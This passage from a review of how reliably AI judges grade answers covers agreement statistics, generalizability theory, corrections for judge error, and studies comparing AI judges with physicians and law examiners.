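| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The low kappa in the first column points to a real weakness. At least one grader failed 15 of the answers, but both graders failed only 5 of those. In the second column, at least one grader failed 55 answers, and both failed 45 of them. A hospital that uses a judge to catch bad advice should worry about the first pair of graders, even though their percent agreement is as high as the second pair's.

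A figure of "90 percent agreement" means little unless the paper also gives the pass rates. If every HealthBench physician marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, the group's overall rate, two of them would agree by chance about 65 percent of the time. Since the physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, kappa would be below 0.44.

Kappas from different sets of answers are not directly comparable either, because kappa depends on the share of answers that are bad. A developer can raise it by choosing test answers so that about half are bad, without improving either grader. Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions, and the same 90 percent agreement counts as moderate in one column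 of the table and substantial in the other.

Plain kappa penalizes a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as much as one between a 1 and a 5. For scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two scores.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, for scores as well as pass-or-fail verdicts, and when some graders have skipped some answers:

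$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores across all answers. If *D*ₒ is 1 and *D*ₑ is 4, alpha is 0.75, slightly below the 0.8 that researchers usually treat as good agreement. Alpha can also measure agreement between repeated runs of one judge. Many judges are less consistent across runs than Tiwari's. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three runs on MT-Bench had an alpha of 0.265 with Llama 3.1 as the judge and 0.507 with DeepSeek-R1.

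The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random error. It has several versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. A grader who always gives 10 points less than a colleague lowers the ICC in the version for absolute agreement, but not in the version for consistency, since the answers stay in the same order.

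An ICC can also describe either one grader's scores or the average of a whole panel's scores, which is much steadier. Tiwari's nine human graders had an ICC of 0.996 for their average score. Nine graders whose individual scores had an ICC of 0.50 would have an ICC of 0.90 for their average.

Averaging over answers has a similar effect. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judges rated 300 answers for traits such as boldness and verbosity. The ICC between people and judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.51, but they agreed much more closely on each model's average rating. A judge's ratings may thus be good enough to compare models on a trait but not to assess any single answer.

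Some reliability figures depend more on the answers than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a coefficient from school testing that measures how strongly the results for different points on a checklist correlate. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for an error-free key. In simulations with the same rate of judge error, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers differed in quality. The judge's two error rates are more informative about its performance. It accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present.

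### Generalizability theory

Each of these statistics usually measures inconsistency from only one source, such as repeated runs or a change of grader. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, splits the variance in scores among several sources. Researchers can then calculate how many judges, prompts, questions or runs they need for consistent scores.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated scores for 120 emails by learners of English to illustrate the difference between consistency across repeated runs and consistency across judges and prompts. Five runs of one judge with one prompt had a median alpha of 0.93. But the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 once the calculation allowed for other judges and prompt wordings that a researcher could equally well have chosen. Running the same judge five times raised it only to 0.78, while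 four calls spread over two judges and two prompts raised it to 0.88. The largest source of error was that different judges ranked the emails differently.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to benchmarks. Here the aim is to compare systems, meaning models with a particular prompt set-up, and the items are the test questions. The scores vary for these reasons:

| Source of variance | Example | What reduces the error |
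|---|---|---|
| System (*s*) | One system writes better answers | Nothing: this is what the benchmark measures |
| Item (*i*) | One question is harder | It cancels out, because all systems answer the same questions |
| Judge (*j*) | One judge is harsher | It cancels out, because all systems face the same judges |
| System × item | One system is unusually good at mathematics | More questions |
| System × judge | One judge likes a system's style more than other judges do | More judges |
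| Item × judge | One judge is harsh on mathematics | It cancels out |
| System × item × judge, and random error | One judge misreads one answer | More questions, judges or runs |

Let *n* with a subscript stand for the number of items, judges or runs. When a benchmark averages each system's scores, the error that remains in a comparison of systems has variance

$$\sigma^2_\delta=\frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

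and the reliability of the comparison is

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_\delta}$$

Suppose a single judge grades everything, so that *n*ⱼ is 1, and the number of questions grows without limit. Every term with *n*ᵢ in the denominator goes to zero. The system-by-judge term has no *n*ᵢ in it, so it stays as large as before, and reliability can never rise above

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}$$

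If a judge scores one system's chatty style higher than most judges do, that system gets a bonus on every question, and adding questions measures the bonus more precisely but doesn't remove it. With the variances that Anand found on MT-Bench, reliability is 0.46 with 30 questions and would be about 0.58 with 300 and 0.60 with 3,000, where it levels off.

### How high is the ceiling?

The algebra was already known, but the value of the ceiling depends on how much real judges disagree about real systems. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments from nine judges, who scored answers from 0 to 5 with one general rubric. The questions came from three public chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a new set that Anand chose because systems' scores on it differed widely. Each public benchmark had answers from 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each.

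Each judge graded everything three times. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical because the service that passed requests to the models was storing earlier replies and sending them again. A study that missed this would have overestimated how consistent its judges were.

Three of the nine judges were included only to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel.

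| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The last column gives the panel size needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, the usual threshold, with 30 questions and three runs. When the estimate covers the nine judges, no question set reaches 0.8 with a single judge, however many questions it has. When it covers only the six current judges, MT-Bench is the only set that falls short. It does so narrowly, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the result could easily go the other way. Reports of reliability should therefore state which judges the figure covers.

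The ceiling applies only when the result is meant to hold for other judges, because the calculation treats the judge as one of many that a researcher might have picked. If a developer only wants to know which system GPT-4.1 scores higher, GPT-4.1's quirks are part of the answer, and adding more questions keeps improving the estimate. In Kishore's example, treating three judges as the only ones of interest raised their reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. But a benchmark score usually comes with a claim that one system is better, and most readers won't take that to mean "better according to this judge".

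A better rubric can raise the ceiling at no extra cost per call. Anand graded the same MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. On matched data from eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

Higher reliability did not make the judges agree much more with human experts. On news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

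### Are published improvements large enough to detect?

The same error variance determines the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can distinguish from noise at the 95 percent level:

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

With one judge, one run and each benchmark's usual number of questions, this ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand also collected 60 improvements that papers had reported on scales convertible to this one. The median improvement was 0.28 points.

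Many of those papers used their own tests, whose error nobody has measured, so the fairest comparison is for the 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference detectable with MT-Bench's 80 questions. The improvements may be real, but the benchmark results can't distinguish them from noise. The 0.54 points are equivalent to nearly a whole point on MT-Bench's own scale, so the difference between a 7.4 and a 7.2 shows very little. This threshold is based on the nine-judge panel and the general rubric, and would probably be lower with only current judges. Using MT-Bench's own rubric lowered the threshold at 30 questions slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56.

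Pairwise comparison gave a higher single-judge ceiling of 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Four judges compared systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, in both orders. Judges who disagree about how many points an answer deserves can apparently still agree that it is better than another. The size of the advantage is uncertain because this part of the study had only 11 usable systems and the lower end of the interval is barely above the best pointwise ceiling of 0.929.

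Small differences are still hard to detect. With one judge and 500 questions, two win rates had to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be detectable. The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7 points, and 37 of them were too small to detect at the benchmarks' normal length.

Readers often cannot check such claims. Anand found 628 papers that might use AI judges and sampled 320, of which 227 used them to compare systems. About 91 percent of those 227 named the judge model and 70 percent gave the number of questions, but only 39 percent identified the exact version of the judge. Only 20 percent stated whether the evaluation was run more than once, and somewhere between 46 and 67 percent reported any measure of uncertainty. A language model extracted these facts from the papers. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed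 with it 88 percent of the time (kappa 0.73).

### When can a judge replace a person?

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and one physician could be poor or excellent, depending on how well physicians agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a yes-or-no test. It requires at least three people who have graded the same 50 to 100 answers, and it has six steps:

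1. Leave one person out.
2. For each answer, measure how well the judge's verdict matches those of the remaining people. Do the same for the person left out.
3. Count the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work.
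5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust the results for the number of tests, since one of several tests may succeed by luck.
6. Accept the judge if it has won against at least half of the people.

Suppose three physicians and an AI judge grade 100 answers, and the judge is compared with one of the physicians on how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 8 answers, the physician does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.88 and the physician's is 0.92. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance of 0.2 from the human's share when the humans are experts, and the judge then wins easily (*t* = −3.6). With the 0.1 they suggest for crowd workers, the evidence would be too weak to say that the judge wins (*t* = −1.3).

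Whether the judge is considered good enough can therefore depend on how much a researcher wants to save. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, but experts often grade the answers where mistakes do the most harm, so a hospital might reasonably choose a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success varied even within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on features of colour but had trouble with shape. No model passed on MT-Bench, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with each other. The experts in the MT-Bench data agreed on only 66 percent of the pairs. When people disagree that much, it is hard to show that a judge matches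 their shared view better than one of them does. A failed test means that the data did not justify replacing people with the judge, but it does not show that the judge was worse.

In large projects, different people often grade different answers, so a test that leaves one person out works less well. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test by repeatedly drawing small panels of human verdicts, replacing one verdict in each panel with the AI judge's, and checking whether agreement within the panels falls by more than a set margin. About 100 answers were often enough for this test.

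### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A judge that does well on every test of this kind still makes mistakes, which distort the scores it produces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. Both are estimated from a sample of answers that people have labeled.

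The judge's passes are a mixture of good answers that it rightly passed and bad answers that it wrongly passed:

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving this for the true pass rate gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 40 percent of a model's answers. The true share of good answers is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. Out of 1,000 answers, about 286 would then be good. The judge would pass 90 percent of those, or 257, and wrongly pass 20 percent of the other 714, or 143, for a total of 400 passes.

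This judge overstates the rate of any model whose true rate is below two thirds and understates the rate of any model above that. It also reduces the differences between models, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7.

Correcting the score also changes its margin of error. If the 40 percent comes from 1,000 answers, the usual 95 percent interval is 37 to 43 percent, which does not include the true rate. Lee and colleagues' interval also includes the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates. With human labels for 100 good and 100 bad answers, the interval around the corrected score of 29 percent is roughly 19 to 38 percent. Most of that width comes from the small number of human labels, so grading more answers with the judge would hardly narrow it.

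### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This divisor is zero for a judge that guesses at random and close to zero for a poor judge, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best alternative methods.

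The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades. Suppose the judge also marks 40 percent of a second model's answers correct, but this model writes its wrong answers so persuasively that the judge's specificity falls to 0.70. The model's true rate is 0.10/0.60, or 17 percent. A developer who measured the error rates on the first model and reused them would report 29 percent for both.

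Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example of judges ranking two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates shared across both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and neither interval came near the true difference. The shared rates didn't fit both models because the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler advises developers to estimate the rates separately for each model before deciding to share them.

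Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that also works for scores. People grade a random sample of each model's answers, and the average difference between their scores and the judge's is used to correct the judge's average for all the answers. If the judge's average is 3.8 and it scored the sample 0.4 points higher than people did, the corrected average is 3.4. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they track people's scores poorly. In the biology case, this version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by around 14 points, and most of its intervals still missed the true difference.

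Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the full test, while the older correction still works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better suited to a fresh random sample for each model, and the older correction to an existing set of labels, if the error rates are stable. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so neither helps when a criterion allows several valid verdicts.

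### Reporting judged results

Many researchers report that a judge has high agreement with people, measured by kappa, and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated this practice and found that the tests often detect differences that do not exist. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, about 37 percent of tests found a false difference, when the rate should have been 5 percent. With scores on a rating scale, false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

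Suppose a judge gives a small bonus for length, and one of two models writes longer answers. If the judge's scores also vary randomly, that variation hides the bonus, but if the judge otherwise agrees closely with human graders, the bonus stands out and looks like a real difference in quality.

Arawjo therefore recommends prediction-powered inference even when agreement looks good, with at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. People should label randomly drawn answers that were not used to tune the judge's prompt. Arawjo also gives a formula for how much precision the judge adds. If people label 50 of 1,000 answers and the squared correlation between judge and people is 0.4, the result is about as precise as 81 human labels would be. If the squared correlation is below about 0.2, the judge is not worth using.

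For some tasks, it may be better to rely on people alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly gave a more precise win rate than using them to correct the judge. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to be worth correcting.

An interval should also cover the choices a researcher could have made differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses generalizability theory to include variation from prompt wording, repeated runs, and the choice of test questions in the margin of error. Leaving out these sources of variation can make a result look much more certain than it is. Anand found that intervals that accounted only for the choice of questions were too narrow by a factor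 of 1.3 to 2.8 because they ignored the choice of judge.

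## Do AI judges apply criteria more consistently than people?

An AI judge usually gives the same or nearly the same verdict when it grades an answer again. In some studies where people and AI judges graded the same answers, the AI judges also agreed with one another more than the people did. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. People sometimes disagree because the criterion or the question is ambiguous, and using a more consistent grader doesn't remove the ambiguity.

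### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench has an unusually detailed record of people applying written criteria to AI answers. To check its grader, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met". Each case paired one response with one criterion. Nearly every case went to exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas investigated why the physicians disagreed.

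Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variance in the verdicts among its sources. Differences in how often physicians answered "met" accounted for only 2.4 percent, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. Strict or lenient physicians were therefore a minor cause of disagreement. When they dropped the votes of the seven physicians whose grading was most unusual, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

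Part of the 81.8 percent reflects real differences between responses, since some meet a criterion that others miss, and physicians can agree about that. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how large that part is. Two verdicts on the same case differ about 22 percent of the time, which implies a variance of 0.11 within cases (half of 0.22), compared with 0.18 for all verdicts. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60 percent of the total variance, and real differences between responses make up the rest of the 81.8 percent, a little over 20 percent of the total.

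Very little predicted which cases would divide the physicians. Which criterion they were applying explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in disagreement. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with value-laden wording, but this wording explained only about 1 percent of the variation. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties, and a program that used the full text of the question, response and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

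### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sorted unwanted variation in professional judgment into types in their book *Noise* (2021). Suppose three physicians judge whether the reply "Take him in if you're worried" meets the criterion "Says when to seek emergency care". One of them answers "met" more often than his colleagues on everything, which is level noise. Another is about as strict as her colleagues overall but much stricter about head injuries, perhaps because she once missed one, which is pattern noise. The last passes the reply on Monday morning and fails the same reply on Friday evening, which is occasion noise. As a formula:

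$$x_{pco}=q_c+l_p+h_{pc}+e_{pco}$$

Here *x* is physician *p*'s verdict on case *c* on occasion *o*, and *q* is the average verdict all physicians would give the case. The other terms are the physician's general leniency (*l*), the physician's particular reaction to this case (*h*) and chance variation on that occasion (*e*).

In HealthBench, level noise is the 2.4 percent. The remainder includes both pattern noise and occasion noise, and nobody can separate them because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could account for 20 to 40 percent of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When the cells were atypical, which is a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. But reading biopsies is a very different task from checking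 a chatbot's reply.

If a single AI judge grades every answer, its leniency and particular reactions are the same for everyone, so they bias the scores but don't cause disagreement. Running the judge again measures only occasion noise, while comparing two physicians measures all three kinds of noise at once. A judge that agrees with itself 95 percent of the time therefore isn't necessarily more consistent than physicians who agree with each other 77.5 percent of the time. An exam board can get the same kind of consistency from people by having one examiner grade every answer to a question.

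### Borderline answers and missing context

Even equally careful graders disagree more about borderline answers than about clear ones. Suppose each physician has a 95 percent chance of marking a criterion as met when the answer is clearly good. Two physicians will then disagree 9.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If the answer is borderline and the chance is 50 percent, they will disagree half the time.

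The HealthBench verdicts fit this pattern. Physicians disagreed on 38.5 percent of cases where they had marked less than half of the verdicts as met, compared with 1.9 percent where they had marked more than 94 percent as met. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because the same verdicts determine both numbers, and near-unanimous verdicts leave little room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with each case left out of its own quality measure. The pattern remained, but it explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

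Missing information also went with disagreement. Through a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Kind of uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2 percent |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4 percent |
| The question lacks context or is unclear | 28.0 percent |

A likely reason is that physicians make different assumptions about missing information. If a parent asks how to treat a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn, for whom a fever is an emergency, while another pictures a healthy ten-year-old. But when the medical evidence is divided, both physicians may know this and can agree that a good answer should include it.

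A benchmark's designers could reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the child's age to the question. The effect may be small, since these labels explained only 3.4 percent of the variation. Nobody has yet added the missing facts and had physicians regrade the same cases, so something else about these questions may be causing the disagreement.

### Grading the same answer twice

Three studies measured how consistently recent models repeat their own grades. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three verdicts on each pairing of an answer with a criterion. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) had Anthropic's coding agent mark the same handwritten university computer graphics exams in two sessions a week apart. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong,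 Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) ran three leading models three times each on answers in the style of the Thai bar exam.

| Study | Judge | Material | Consistency with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdani and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Yes-or-no criteria in medicine and science | 95 percent agreement, kappa 0.87 |
| AlGhamdi | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 15 exam papers, marked out of 20 | ICC 0.96 |
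| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 law answers, marked out of 10 | Alpha 0.998 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same answers | Alpha 0.945 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | The same answers | Alpha 0.877 |

These figures are high, especially compared with the pathologists' 53 percent, but the bar examiners did not grade any answer twice, so there is no human figure for the same material. Consistency also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. AlGhamdi cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.985 across repeated gradings at temperature 0, but only 0.750 at temperature 1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and still only Claude gave practically identical scores each time.

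A rubric score can be unstable even when each verdict behind it usually repeats. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and each verdict has an independent 95 percent chance of repeating. All ten verdicts on one answer will then repeat only about 60 percent of the time, and all 20 verdicts on two answers only about 36 percent of the time, so two answers with similar totals can easily switch ranks.

Yazdani and colleagues compared repeated sets of verdicts on answers that one model had written to the same question. When they added up the points, only about 71 percent of the pairs of answers with different totals kept their order from one set to another. Such answers resemble each other, and in groups of eight, all the answers received the same verdict on 52 to 80 percent of the criteria. Their order therefore depended on the remaining criteria, on which the judge was less consistent. Its agreement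 with itself fell to 89 percent on criteria that between 10 and 90 percent of the answers met.

### Comparing several judges with several people

A fairer comparison is between disagreement among AI judges and disagreement among people on the same material. Anand made one using SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had all rated 16 summarising systems on the same 100 articles. For each group of raters, Anand measured how much they disagreed about which systems were better, as a proportion of the real differences between systems. A single rater's reliability can be at most 1 / (1 + this proportion).

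| Raters | Disagreement about systems | Highest reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 0.07–0.13 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Experts | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Crowd workers | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The judges agreed with each other more than the experts did on how to rank the systems. Anand describes this as the judges being more "self-consistent", but no rater graded the same summary twice, so the comparison did not test whether individual raters were consistent with themselves. The judges may have agreed because they all recognised good summaries, or because they shared a preference that the experts did not have. Anand also cautions that the comparison covers one quality on one dated task, and probably makes the judges look better than they are.

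### Severity and use of the scale

The physicians in HealthBench hardly differed in severity, but they only had to choose between "met" and "not met". Longer scales leave more room for disagreement. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. The scale ran from 0 to 18, with 4 as the lowest passing grade. Only 42 percent of grades were within one point of the answer's average. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, though some extreme grades are likely with 23 graders. If the grades followed a normal distribution, that gap would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is still enough to fail many answers that deserve a narrow pass.

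AI judges also differ in severity. In the Thai study, 12 of the 15 answers raised no dispute about what the rules required. The three examiners' average scores on those answers were between 5.50 and 6.25 out of 10, while GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 7.41 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale averaged 4.71. The study included 26 models, which would be expected to cover a wider range than three people, but it still overstates the agreement on the undisputed answers by calling it "universal."

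Some AI judges grade more leniently than people, and others more harshly. Claude Code gave the computer-graphics students marks that were 0.68 points higher, on a 20-point scale, than their teacher's. AlGhamdi reviews a study of 4,315 essays in which Claude and GPT models gave lower scores than human raters, and the GPT models were the strictest. If a judge's marks are too high or too low by about the same amount on all papers, a school can measure the difference on a sample and correct for it.

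A poor use of the scale is harder to correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 Thai answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, but its scores could not distinguish a weak pass from a good one. GPT-5.4 Mini instead gave high scores to nearly any answer that reached the right conclusion, even when it noted in its explanation that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. A judge with either problem could give the same scores every time while ignoring differences that the marking rules require it to notice.

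### When the marking rules are silent

The Thai study mainly examined what AI judges and human examiners do when the rules leave a question open. Three qualified examiners wrote three new business law questions and an official answer to each. Forty-two law students and eight AI models then sat the exam, and the examiners did not know that some candidates were models. For the comparison, all three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers. Every grader had the question, the official answer and the marking regulation.

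Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point with "unusable" reasoning, 5 or 6 with "acceptable" reasoning and 7 or 8 with "good" reasoning. The regulation does not specify how to classify sensible reasoning that does not cite the section of the law that decides the case.

Three candidates answered a question about whether a company had to pay for refrigerators, which depended on its directors' authority. They reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, not the section that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Examiner A treated the missing citation as fatal, but Examiners B and C found the reasoning good enough without it.

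| Grader | Average on the 12 other answers | Average on the 3 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 5.50 | 1.33 |
| Examiner B | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| Examiner C | 6.08 | 7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.92 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.21 | 5.83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.25 | 6.00 |

This is a clear case of pattern noise. Examiner A was only slightly stricter than the others in general, but more than five points stricter about this one omission, so adding a constant to all of A's marks would not have removed the disagreement. The three AI judges in the table noticed the omission too. They all named the missing section in their explanations of all three scores, but still put the answers in a different class from A.

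None of the 26 judges adopted A's reading, and almost none treated the omission as fatal. Twenty-two gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.33, but its scores for the three answers were erratic, at 1.0, 0.5 and 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the group of 22 as siding with B and C, but only 16 judges had averages within the 6 to 8 points that B and C gave. Several of the others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, took a middle reading in which the reasoning was "acceptable".

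On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners and the three judges in the table were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the judges. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. So the judges' apparent advantage came almost entirely from one gap in the regulation, which all three judges filled in a similar way.

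The sample is small. The three disputed answers all came from one question, and the "majority" was two people. With different examiners, A's reading might have been more common. The 95 percent interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges.

Still, developers who pick the model that best matches a human panel's average will tend to pick one that follows the panel's majority. Anyone who sees only that judge's steady scores will not know that a qualified examiner would have failed some of the answers. Using a model that knows more law may not help. Eight of the study's judges also took the exam, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 20 points out of 30 while Grok 4.1 Fast earned 8. As judges, they gave the disputed answers almost the same average, 6.00 and 6.50.

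### How much the judges depend on their instructions

Agreement among the three main judges in the Thai study fell from an alpha of 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers removed the marking regulation from the prompt, and to 0.47 when they removed the official answer instead. Without the regulation, GPT-5.4 Pro's average score also rose by 0.87 points. The examiners always had both documents, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. The examiners could at least have drawn on their training and years of marking under the same rules.

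Instructions can also change how harshly a judge grades. AlGhamdi describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 graded medical students' short answers. Without a rubric written for the question, the model scored the answers about 0.4 points higher than human graders did on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared when the model had such a rubric. In HealthBench, the wording of the criteria had little to do with how often physicians disagreed, but the comparison is loose because the physicians always had a specific criterion to apply.

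### Are the more consistent verdicts also more correct?

In an experiment by Xue and colleagues on five models, the models that were more consistent with themselves were not more accurate against human graders. In the exam study, Claude Code made mistakes that could easily recur. It sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the student had not shown an understanding of the concept, and it had trouble with hand-drawn diagrams.

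AlGhamdi nevertheless found close agreement on total marks. On 20 papers, Claude Code's marks had a correlation of 0.97 with the teacher's and differed from them by an average of 0.85 out of 20. AlGhamdi was both the teacher and the only human grader, so the comparison cannot distinguish a correct mark from one that AlGhamdi would give. AlGhamdi concludes that the system can help with objective and short-answer questions but should not replace the teacher on drawings or in borderline cases.

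On the news summaries that Anand analysed, even a highly repeatable ranking by AI judges poorly predicted which systems the experts liked best. The judges identified the experts' top three systems only 23 to 32 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for random choice. Adding more judges or articles did not improve this. The experts are an imperfect standard, since they disagreed among themselves more than the judges did. Even so, the judges' greater consistency would have done little to help a developer find the systems that experts prefer.

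BenGER, the German law benchmark, offers a more encouraging comparison. German law students learn to solve a case by naming the rule that might apply, defining its terms, matching the facts to each term and stating the result. The rubric awards up to 100 points for ten qualities, most of them tied to these steps. For each of 15 new cases, Nagl and colleagues selected one solution by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three people and the main AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each of the 45 solutions.

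The human graders disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest of their three scores 23.9 points apart on average. On the German grade scale the gap was 5.2 points, which Nagl and colleagues compare to Hufeld's 6.47. But three graders should produce a much smaller range than 23 graders. Under the same assumption of normally distributed grades, a 5.2-point range among three graders implies a standard deviation of about 3.1, nearly twice that in Hufeld's experiment.

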